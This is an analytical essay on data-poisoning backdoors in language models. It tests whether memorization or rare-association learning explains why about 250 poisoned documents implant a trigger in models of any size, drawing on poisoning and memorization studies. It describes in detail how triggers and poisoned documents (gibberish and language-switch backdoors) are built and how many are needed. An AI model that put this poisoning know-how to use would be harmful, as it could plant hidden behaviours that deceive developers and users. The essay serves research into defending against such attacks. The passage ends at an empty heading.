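# Memorization and rare-association learning as explanations for backdoors implanted by a fixed number of documents

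## What a backdoor is and how it might resemble a memory

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be an odd word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. Anyone who can get documents into a model's training data can try to implant a backdoor by writing documents in which the trigger and the behavior occur together. Researchers call this data poisoning. A successful attack leaves the model's ordinary behavior intact, so the usual tests can miss it, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out.

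In the experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, even though the larger models read far more clean text. One explanation is that a network learns the link between a trigger and its behavior as it would any rare association, meaning a link between a cue and a response that occurs only a few times in the training data, and that larger networks learn and keep such links better. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what it means to learn a backdoor as a rare association, which can be read in at least three ways.

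### How a model learns from text

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, it does this over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, according to how well it predicted. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Orsa Velling was born in Tarnmouth", about an invented person and town. The first time the model processes the sentence, it might give "Tarnmouth" (treated here as a single token) a probability of one in a thousand. The loss on that token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is about 6.9. The algorithm then takes a gradient step, which shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability doubles, the loss falls to about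 6.2.

The model processes a batch of many sequences, averages their gradients and then takes one step. In a batch of 2,048 sequences, the Velling sentence supplies one of the 2,048 gradients being averaged. An exposure is one occasion in training when the model sees a given sequence, fact, task example or poison. Ten copies of the sentence spread over ten batches influence ten separate steps, while ten copies in one batch influence a single step more strongly. This difference may matter for backdoors, because Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the attack.

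After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. A pretrained model given "Where was Orsa Velling born?" may well continue with a second quiz question, because web pages often list several questions in a row. Fine-tuning trains it to answer instead. Attackers can add poisoned data at either stage.

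### Poison count and poison rate

To compare a backdoor with the birthplace example, suppose an attacker uses the made-up word "marrowfinch" as a trigger. The attacker writes documents that begin in English, contain the word, and continue in German, hoping that a model trained on them will switch to German whenever the word appears in a prompt. Souly and colleagues tested a language switch of this kind. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the implanted behavior. If 90 out of 100 triggered prompts produce German continuations, the rate is 90%. They also measured how often the model stays in English when there is no trigger, and how often it does so after a similar word, such as "marrowfish", which should not cause a switch. Some poisoning attacks have no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues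 (2024) also trained models to favor one brand of printer over another. This affects every user who asks about printers, so it is not a backdoor.

The amount of poison an attacker needs can be measured as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples, or as a poison rate, the fraction of all training data that is poisoned. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens on which a model with 600 million parameters would normally train in these experiments, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for a model with 13 billion parameters. Dilution means adding clean data while the poison count stays fixed.

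Larger models are trained on more text because this uses computing power efficiently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported, from more than 400 training runs, that the number of training tokens should double whenever model size doubles. The rule of thumb is D ≈ 20N, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. Training that follows it is called compute-optimal, or "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model used to test it, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio holds steady across model sizes because, in the fitted formula for the loss, the benefits of adding parameters and adding tokens fall off at nearly the same rate. Developers often deliberately train small models on more tokens than the ratio suggests, because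 small models are cheap to run. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Earlier work described attackers by the percentage of training data they could poison. Zhang and colleagues assumed 0.1% of the pretraining data, which they thought feasible because, by a conservative estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on, which allows for a poison rate of up to 0.27%. But a fixed percentage becomes a vast amount of text for a large model. At 1,680 tokens a document, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for a compute-optimal model of 600 million parameters and more than 800,000 for one of Chinchilla's size. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 2025 experiments, calls the percentage measure unrealistic for this reason. Zhang and colleagues also trained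 all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given rate always meant the same number of poisoned tokens, and they could not tell from their runs which of the two mattered.

To pull the two apart, let n* be the threshold count, the smallest poison count that implants a working backdoor in a given model and training set. A working formula is

n* ∝ D^b / N^a

where the data exponent b expresses how fast the threshold rises with clean data and the size exponent a how fast it falls with model size. The old assumption amounts to b = 1 and a = 0: twice the data, twice the poison. In compute-optimal training D grows in proportion to N, so n* grows as N^(b−a), and the threshold stays flat whenever a equals b. Both might be zero, in which case neither size nor clean data makes any difference. Or both might be, say, 0.5. Then doubling the clean data alone would raise the threshold by about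 41%, doubling the model alone would cut it by about 29%, and doubling both would leave it where it was. The memory explanation is a claim of this offsetting kind: dilution costs the attacker something, and model size pays it back.

### Three things that go by the name of memory

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found no widely accepted definition of memorization and noted that many papers use the word to mean learning or fitting. One formal definition in their survey measures how much less likely a model is to get an example right when that example is left out of its training data. This definition suits a lone fact better than a backdoor. If one of 250 poisoned documents were removed, the other 249 would probably still implant the backdoor, so no single document would count as memorized. It is more useful here to distinguish senses of memory by what the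 model has to do when tested.

The narrowest kind of memorization is verbatim memorization, in which a model reproduces a training sequence word for word when prompted with its beginning. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when given p and always choosing the most likely next token. For the birthplace, this requires only that the model complete "Orsa Velling was born in" with "Tarnmouth". For the trigger, it requires that the model, given the opening of a poisoned document up to and including "marrowfinch", produce the exact German sentences that followed in that document.

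*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here Orsa Velling, birthplace and Tarnmouth. A model has stored the fact if it produces the object however the relation is worded, but not when the question is about something else. It should answer "Tarnmouth" when asked "Which town does Orsa Velling come from originally?" If it gives the same answer when asked where she died, it has stored only a pair of names, which *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) distinguishes from storing the fact itself. The corresponding test for the trigger is whether "marrowfinch" still makes the model produce German when the familiar English around it is reworded.

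Models can have either of these kinds of memory without the other. Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) points out that a model may reproduce a text exactly and still fail to answer questions about it. Part 3.2 gives figures for invented biographies. Models pretrained on a single wording of each biography, then fine-tuned on questions about some of the people, correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the others. With five wordings and shuffled sentences, they answered over 96.6%. Conversely, *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) notes that models very often learn facts from documents they cannot recite.

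Neither sense quite covers what an attacker wants from "marrowfinch", which is for the model to apply a rare conditional rule to new inputs. A birthplace question has one right answer however it is phrased, but the right response to the trigger depends on the prompt. After a cake recipe, the model should continue in German about cake, using sentences that were not in its training data. The birthplace example would fit this third sense only if the training data showed a few Vellings, all born in Tarnmouth, and the test asked about a Velling who was not in that data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study this kind of learning by mixing rare tasks into training data and testing which models learn them.

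### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The hypothesis therefore has three versions, which differ in strength. In the string version, a backdoor is a memorized string. In the fact version, the model learns the link from trigger to behavior as it learns a rarely mentioned fact. In the rule version, it learns the backdoor as it learns a rare conditional rule. Anyone who holds the string version has to specify which string is memorized, and some attacks leave few candidates. In the backdoor that Anthropic describes, which makes the model produce gibberish, each poisoned document contains different random text, so the trigger is the only part of the poison that repeats.

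The table shows what each version predicts. Retention is how much of what the model learned from one exposure remains at the next exposure or at the end of training. Interference occurs when updates from other training data undo a learned association.

| | Memorized string | Rare fact | Rare conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Identical copies count for most; varied poisons do less | Small gains add up until the backdoor works | Gains add up only in a model large enough to keep them |
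| Model size | Larger models need fewer copies, with no sharp cutoff | Larger models gain more from each exposure | Below some size the rule never takes hold |
| Dilution | Hurts, through longer gaps between copies | Hurts, and badly once gaps outlast retention | Hurts, by making the rule rarer; a larger model can compensate |
| Forgetting after the last poison | Fast | Gradual, and slower after varied poisons | Fast in small models, slow in large ones |
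| New prompts | Fails unless the prompt resembles a poisoned document | Works under new wordings, better after varied poisons | Works on unfamiliar subjects too |

Most of the string column comes from Carlini and colleagues. Within one family of models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of test sequences that a model could complete exactly by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences when prompted with 50 tokens of the original context and 65% when prompted with 450, so a string-like backdoor ought to weaken in unfamiliar contexts. They did not vary the amount of clean data for a fixed model, so the entry on dilution is inferred from other researchers' findings on forgetting.

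In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the training data of partly trained models. Each exposure immediately raised the probability of the right answer, and the gain then decayed along a power law. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases but were forgotten faster. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but a model late in its training gained no more than the same model earlier. If the gain decays completely before the next exposure, learning starts again from nothing. This makes it harder to explain a backdoor as a learned fact. With 250 poisoned documents spread evenly, a model sees one every 48 million tokens in a 12-billion-token run and about every billion tokens in a 260-billion-token run, so the larger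 model has to learn more from each document, retain it across far more text, or both.

In the rule version, features compete for room inside the network. Huang and colleagues define a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task. In their simplified model, a rare feature survives only if its utility is at least that of the weakest common feature for which the network has room. Otherwise the network repeatedly learns and loses it. A larger network has already learned weaker common features, so this threshold is lower, and its updates on common material are smaller and overwrite less. Because frequency is a rate, adding clean data lowers the backdoor's utility towards the threshold, while adding size lowers the threshold. Both a and b are therefore positive, but the argument so far gives no reason for them to be equal.

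The size at which a model learns a rule also depends on the rule's complexity, which is hard to judge in advance for backdoors. The tasks that Huang and colleagues added to language-model training were entirely new to the models, whereas a model that already writes German only has to learn when to use it.

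## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

In their largest runs, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger, an even simpler behavior than switching to German. Zhang and colleagues had already found that this attack survived the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Their runs all used the same 100 billion tokens, so that rate amounts to a million poisoned tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased model size and clean data together.

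### Gibberish after a trigger

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount of text, to see how the amount of clean data matters when model size stays the same. In each of these eight combinations of size and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

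Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text from the Pile, a public collection of training data. Then came the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and after it 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. (The average length that Souly and colleagues report, 1,680 tokens, is about twice what these ranges imply. Perhaps the models' own tokenizer cut the random tokens into smaller pieces.)

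Souly and colleagues tested each model by having it continue 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that chose every token at random from 400 equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 400. Without the trigger, the models' perplexity stayed below about 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which is when the damage to the text becomes noticeable.

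The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. If the number of poisoned documents needed had grown in proportion to the training data, a threshold between 100 and 250 for the smallest model would have meant a threshold between about 2,200 and 5,400 for the largest.

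Anthropic published plots of when the backdoor appeared during training. Because the poisoned documents are spread evenly on average, a model halfway through training has seen about half of them, whatever its size. The table converts approximate readings from these plots into counts of poisoned documents seen, for the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Backdoor appears, 250 documents | Backdoor appears, 500 documents |
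|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% of the way through, after about 190 poisons | 20–25%, after 100–125 poisons |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45%, after about 110 | 20–25%, after 100–125 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60%, after 140–150 | 20–25%, after 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60%, after 140–150 | 20–25%, after 100–125 |

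The curves for the four model sizes nearly coincide with 500 poisoned documents but diverge with 250. With 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly. The trigger raised its perplexity by about 240 at the end, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. The poisons in these runs are twice as far apart as in the runs with 500, and the smallest model seems to have needed more of them before the backdoor appeared. A small model would behave this way if it forgot between exposures.

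That is weak evidence, though. The 2-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor before the two larger ones did, which the memory explanation does not predict, and each setting had only three seeds. Developers also usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so poisoned documents seen late may have less effect for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

The curves stay flat for the first hundred or so poisoned documents and then climb steeply. Some of this suddenness comes from measuring perplexity, which grows exponentially with average loss. If the average loss on triggered text rose steadily from 3 to 4 to 5 to 6, perplexity would go from 20 to 55 to 148 to 403, with most of the rise in the last step. The early poisoned documents may therefore have produced the small, accumulating gains that the fact version of the hypothesis predicts, even though the curves look flat at that stage.

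The string version explains the results much less well. Since the gibberish never repeats, a model could at best have memorized a few of the random sequences and recited one after the trigger. It would then assign a high probability to each next token, and its perplexity would be low. (This assumes that the perplexity is computed from the model's own probabilities, as Anthropic's description suggests.) A perplexity in the hundreds means that the model spreads probability over many tokens, so it must have learned something more general from the poison, something like "after this word, anything can follow". The ordinary text before the trigger also varied, and the test excerpts were new.

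That leaves the fact version and the rule version. Gibberish outputs do little to distinguish them, because the right response to the trigger hardly depends on the prompt.

### Switching to German in a half-trained model

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German instead of making it unusable. They would have preferred a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but a model that has only been pretrained tends to continue harmful text anyway, so the backdoor's effect would be visible only after safety training. A language switch is visible immediately, is easy to score, and depends little on how capable the model is.

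To save computing power, Souly and colleagues resumed training from checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. The checkpoints came from the 6.9-billion-parameter model in Pythia, an open family of models, and let them continue under nearly the original conditions. In each poisoned sequence of 2,048 tokens, they placed a trigger of three Latin-looking words at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. The German therefore differed from one sequence to the next, as the gibberish had.

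#### Poison rate

They trained for 300 steps from the checkpoint halfway through Pythia's training, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on. At a low rate, the model took more steps and more clean text to reach a given number, but it was then about as thoroughly backdoored as a model trained at a high rate. The backdoors were also precise, in that the models kept to English without the trigger and nearly always did so after a similar-looking trigger.

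The rates cover a 50-fold range, wider than the 21.7-fold range between the smallest and largest models trained from scratch. But the gaps between poisons were short at every rate. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so even a rate of 0.1% means one poisoned sequence per batch on average, or one every two million tokens. In the from-scratch runs with 250 documents, the average gap was about 23 times as long for the smallest model and 500 times as long for the largest. If a model needs tens of millions of tokens to forget a poison, the poisons in these Pythia runs were too close together for the forgetting to show.

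#### Packing poisons into batches

Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned documents in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they inserted such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed, but when each batch contained a higher share of them, the model had to be trained on more to reach the same attack success.

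This result led Souly and colleagues to hypothesize that the number of successive poisoned steps matters, which they leave for others to test. A thousand poisoned documents influence about ten steps at a density of 10% and about two at 50%. The denser runs learned the backdoor in slightly fewer steps, so extra poison in a batch does help the model learn it, but with sharply diminishing returns.

The problem would seldom affect a realistic attacker. A run of 12 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size has nearly 6,000 steps, so 250 scattered documents would almost all land in separate batches. But if the guess is right, the poison count in the from-scratch runs is a proxy for the number of poisoned steps, and there is no obvious reason why that number should rise with dataset size.

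#### When the poison arrives

In the last of these experiments, Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's 143,000-batch training run. They trained each on entirely poisoned batches, using the same small step size for all three. Every checkpoint reached high attack success after about four batches, although the latest had been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest. When they repeated this with the step sizes Pythia had originally used at those points, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, though the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint.

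Clean text could hinder an attacker by making a model harder to teach or by erasing what it has already learned about the trigger. The checkpoint runs test only whether the model becomes harder to teach. All the clean text came before the poison, and the poisoned batches followed one another directly, so the model had no time to forget between them. The result agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model gains no more from an exposure to a fact late in training than it did earlier. But the memory explanation depends mainly on clean text erasing what the model has learned.

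The same limitation probably applies to an equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Pythia results. It gives the attack success rate as

0.0047^(0.37^β)

where β is the amount of poison, and it has no term for the amount of clean data. The predicted success rate is about 0.5% when β is 0, 14% when it is 1, 48% when it is 2 and 90% when it is 4. They describe β as the number of poisoned samples, but those values are plausible only if it counts whole batches of poison, as in the checkpoint runs. If so, the missing term means that clean text read before the poison made no difference. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other functions would fit the data, and that small changes to the data could yield a different equation.

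### Two readings of a flat threshold

In the from-scratch runs, the threshold changes little when model size and data grow together. In the working formula, n* ∝ D^b / N^a, this means that a and b are close to each other. If both are well above zero, dilution and model size offset each other (cancellation). If both are near zero, neither has much effect (indifference).

Souly and colleagues come close to the cancellation reading in their introduction. They note that clean data might dilute the poison, then add that larger models "are also more sample efficient and can learn from fewer examples". For this they cite, among other works, Bowen's *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones picked up harmful behavior from less exposure. When they later compare their results with Bowen's, they suggest that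 model size may help the attacker, provided that adding clean data causes "at least a small dampening", but whether it does is the question in dispute.

They did not test sample efficiency as a cause, which would require training models of different sizes on the same text with the same poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since trained models of three sizes on one fixed corpus and found that attack success rose with size. But they too only hypothesize that the cause is larger models' better retention of rare associations.

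Indifference needs a different mechanism. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it may leave the link between trigger and behavior mostly unchanged. A fixed number of poisoned steps would then implant the backdoor in a model of any size. The Pythia results fit this quite well, but further clean training after the last poison slowly weakened the switch to German. Clean text therefore erases some of the backdoor, and b is unlikely to be exactly zero. The amount erased in a from-scratch run is harder to estimate, because the Pythia models had learned their backdoor in a short burst.

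Anthropic's heading for the main result, "Model size does not matter for poisoning success", suggests that model size has no effect. The runs do not establish this, because the larger models were also trained on more text, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that took part in the work, describes the result more safely in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, saying that the number of documents required did not increase with model or dataset size. The distinction matters when training is not compute-optimal. Training a small model on much more text would raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs if the two effects cancel out, but would leave it unchanged if neither model size nor dataset size has an effect.

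### How closely the runs pin down the exponents

Souly and colleagues do not estimate a or b, but their results imply some bounds if the thresholds follow a pure power law and three seeds per setting were enough to tell success from failure.

At every size, the threshold lies somewhere between 100 documents, which failed, and 250, which worked. The thresholds of the smallest and largest models can therefore differ by a factor of at most 2.5. Between those models, parameters and training tokens both grow by a factor of 21.7. So

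|b − a| < ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30

This rules out the old assumption, under which b − a would be 1, but does not show that b − a is zero. A threshold of 105 documents at 600 million parameters and 240 at 13 billion would have produced the same successes and failures.

The runs with half and double data allow a bound on b alone, because model size stays fixed while the data vary fourfold. Again the thresholds can differ by a factor of at most 2.5:

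b < ln 2.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.66

This bound is loose. If b were 0.5, the smallest model's threshold might be 110 poisoned documents on half the data and 220 on double the data. The attack would still have failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 in both cases.

The design happens to include one comparison that nearly isolates model size. The 600-million-parameter model with double data trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data trained on 20 billion, so the token counts are close while the sizes differ by a factor of 3.3. The same arithmetic puts *a* below about 0.76, which is a weak bound.

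The timing of the backdoor is more informative than the final successes and failures. Take a model of fixed size. Its densest successful setting had 500 poisons in half the usual data, and its sparsest had 250 poisons in double the data, with eight times as much clean text between one poison and the next. In Anthropic's plots, the backdoor appeared after roughly 100 to 250 poisons in both. So the sparse run needed at most 2.5 times as many poisons, and since each came with eight times as much clean text, the model had by then read at most 20 times as much clean text in all. This gives

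b < ln 2.5 / ln 20 ≈ 0.31

By the same reasoning, an exponent of 0.5 would have required eight times as many poisoned documents in the sparse run, but the plots show nothing close to an eightfold difference.

This tighter bound also assumes that a model partway through training behaves like one whose training ended there. If a barely trained model learns less from each poison, the dense runs would look slower than they should, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. Shrinking gradient steps would instead exaggerate the effect, because they would slow learning in the sparse runs, where the poisons arrive later. The readings from the plots are also approximate.

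If the bound is roughly right, the two effects could still cancel, but both would be modest. With a and b both at 0.3, the additional clean text in the 13-billion-parameter run would multiply the attacker's threshold by about 2.5, and the additional parameters would divide it by the same amount. To explain the flat result, a model more than twenty times as large would need a memory advantage of about a factor of 2.5.

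## Measurements of word-for-word memorization across model sizes

If larger models offset the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger corpus, they should show a similar advantage in other tests of memory. Verbatim memorization is a natural test because researchers have measured it across a wide range of model sizes. The results are relevant to both exponents in the working formula, a (how many fewer copies of a text a larger model needs) and b (how many more copies a text needs in a larger corpus).

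### How the test works and what it misses

Carlini and colleagues prompted models with all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of training passages up to 500 tokens long. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

A model can pass this test without having memorized anything, for example by continuing a list of consecutive numbers. To see how often this happened, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%, so most of its successes were due to memorization.

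That sample deliberately included many passages that occur often in the training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, carefully removed duplicates and got a different result. As the training set grew, the share of training passages that a model could complete fell until it was almost the same as the share for passages it had never seen. The model could complete the remaining passages without having memorized them.

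The test can also miss memories that are too weak for recitation. A model may assign a lower loss to a familiar passage than to an unfamiliar one and still fail to recite it correctly. This is a problem for any comparison with backdoors, because the number of copies needed for memorization depends on how researchers measure it.

### Fewer exposures for larger models

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how quickly models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters memorize their training text. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first when given the true text before it, which is a more lenient criterion than recitation. They defined T(N, τ) as the number of times a model with N parameters must be trained on each example before it has memorized a fraction τ of the training set.

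On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens, T(N, 0.9) fell steadily as models grew. At τ = 0.4, size made almost no difference, because every model reached that threshold within a few passes through the data. Between these two thresholds, the advantage of size grew gradually with τ. The size exponent therefore depends on how strict the test is. Presumably many of the easiest tokens can be predicted from grammar and context, while the hardest require memory of the particular text. A lenient test of a backdoor, such as a rise of 50 in perplexity, might likewise miss an advantage of larger models that a stricter test would detect.

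The advantage persisted when Tirumala and colleagues gave all sizes the same learning rate, and larger models also memorized more before they began to overfit. The one exception was among models trained to fill in masked words, where larger models were slower to reach low values of τ on WikiText-103, though faster to reach high ones. Tirumala and colleagues also found that after a model stops seeing a text, its memory of the text declines towards a floor, which is higher in larger models. This is direct evidence for better retention, but they compared sizes on the same data, so the results give no information about b.

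In a side experiment, Tirumala and colleagues put a unique document number, which the model read as a single token, in front of every training example. A model with 125 million parameters then memorized the examples faster, even compared with a control that had the new tokens in its vocabulary but not in its training text. They suggest that names and numbers in ordinary text also serve as labels that help a model tell passages apart. An odd trigger word might be easy to learn for the same reason, although it labels a group of documents rather than one.

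Carlini and colleagues likewise varied only N, using four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They found that memorization rose with the logarithm of both model size and repetition. If the two effects add, multiplying model size by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by that factor to the power a, where a is the size slope divided by the repetition slope. A tenfold increase in size raised memorization by 19 percentage points, so if a tenfold increase in repetition raised it by 38, for example, a would be 0.5.

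### What survives a few exposures

The passages in these studies had often appeared dozens or hundreds of times. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) instead showed 600 new sentences one to three times to each of 19 pretrained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. After one exposure, almost all the models usually assigned a lower loss to a sentence they had seen than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. The best models, typically the larger ones, could recite the second half of a sentence very well after two exposures, and most models could do so almost perfectly after three.

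Orhan showed one model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, the sentences three times and then continued to train it on news text. Recall dropped steeply over the first ten or so updates and then declined slowly. Recall of ordinary sentences was still above chance after 100,000 updates. For sequences of random words or characters, recall had fallen to chance after about ten updates, although the model could still distinguish random word sequences it had studied from new ones.

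This makes it even less likely that the gibberish backdoor consists of memorized strings. At Pythia's batch size, 250 poisoned documents in 12 billion tokens would arrive about 23 steps apart, and after that many steps a model like Orhan's could no longer recite a random sequence. The weaker trace that remains might be enough for gains to accumulate. But Orhan's training runs were brief and used settings chosen to maximize memory, so the timescales may not carry over to pretraining.

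Orhan tested retention at only one size, so the experiment does not show whether larger models forget more slowly. Orhan also tested a model with the same architecture but only 143 million tokens of earlier training, instead of 402 billion, and it learned and forgot in much the same way. Like the poisoning of Pythia checkpoints, this suggests that earlier training on clean text does not make a model much harder to teach.

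### Which texts larger models add

A larger model might memorize more simply because it is better at reciting software licenses and other common text, which would be of little use to an attacker with a few documents. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) separates this kind of memorization from others by sorting the passages that Pythia models had memorized into three groups. Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data. Reconstruction covers sequences that follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or rising numbers, and recollection covers everything else.

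The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only model size varied. All three groups grew with model size, but recollection grew fastest and reconstruction barely increased. Recollected sequences rose from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. The total number of memorized sequences also grew, so the number of recollected sequences increased by more than this factor of 2.5.

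This fits the idea that size helps most with rare material, but some of the recollected sequences were less rare than the label implies. Many came from legal or religious texts. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized small differences between versions of a familiar text, such as two translations of the same verse. A model that can already recite one version needs to learn little more to recite another.

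They also found that rare tokens make recollection less likely, which seems to conflict with the faster learning from unique document numbers. Perhaps rare tokens are good cues but hard to produce. In a backdoor attack, the trigger is in the prompt, so the model only has to respond to it.

### The same texts in a smaller and a larger corpus

Studies of finished models seldom separate the effects of model size and training data. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from how well they predict famous texts. It assumes that these texts make up about the same fraction of every training corpus. If so, a model trained on more data has also seen more copies of them, and its better memory could come from repetition as well as size.

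In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.2 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, with models of each size trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, benchmark questions and other material, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They removed matching documents from the web text to keep these counts accurate, and used the same batch size and peak learning rate in all runs. For comparison, they trained a corresponding set of models without the insertions.

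#### More clean text

In nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion with the same number of copies. So for verbatim text, b is greater than zero, and how much a model memorizes from a fixed number of copies depends on the size of the corpus.

The abstract of *Hubble* makes the stronger claim that memorization is determined by frequency relative to corpus size. Taken literally, this means b = 1, so five times the data would require five times the copies. The comparison does not establish this, because any positive b, including 0.2, would predict weaker memorization in the larger corpus at equal counts. A proper test would compare texts at equal rates, for instance 16 copies in the smaller corpus against 80 in the larger, but the closest available count is 64.

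#### A larger model

The effect of size can be estimated from how well each model's losses separate inserted texts from texts it never saw. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has the lower loss of the two, for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. A value of 0.5 is chance. (The 8-billion-parameter model trained without the insertions scored between 0.46 and 0.55, so small differences mean little.)

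| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Benchmark questions, 1B | Benchmark questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

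For book passages, the larger model reached 0.73 with 16 copies and the smaller one with 64, so the smaller model needed four times as many. Interpolating between the rows gives a factor of about 3.3 for biographies and 7.3 for benchmark questions. The larger model has 6.9 times as many parameters, which puts *a* between roughly 0.6 and 1.0:

ln 3.3 / ln 6.9 ≈ 0.6 and ln 7.3 / ln 6.9 ≈ 1.0

This is a rough estimate from one pair of models, but the effect is large. The cancellation reading of the poisoning experiments requires an exponent of only about 0.3, and larger models' advantage in remembering exact text is clearly at least that large.

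The effect of model size on memorization may even be too large to explain the flat threshold in the poisoning experiments. That threshold requires *a* and *b* to be within about 0.3 of each other, and the timing of the backdoors suggested that *b* is below about 0.31. So *a* can be at most about 0.6, the bottom of the range for exact text. If backdoors behaved like memorized passages, larger models should probably have needed noticeably fewer poisoned documents than they did, unless dilution weakens backdoors more than the timing suggests.

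The last row of the table also counts against the idea that only a large model can retain a memory across long stretches of clean text. With 256 copies in 500 billion tokens, a text appeared about once every 2 billion tokens, nearly twice the average gap between the 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter run. The 1.2-billion-parameter model still distinguished such texts from unseen ones almost perfectly. A small model can evidently accumulate small gains over long gaps, at least when every copy is identical.

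#### Early and late insertions

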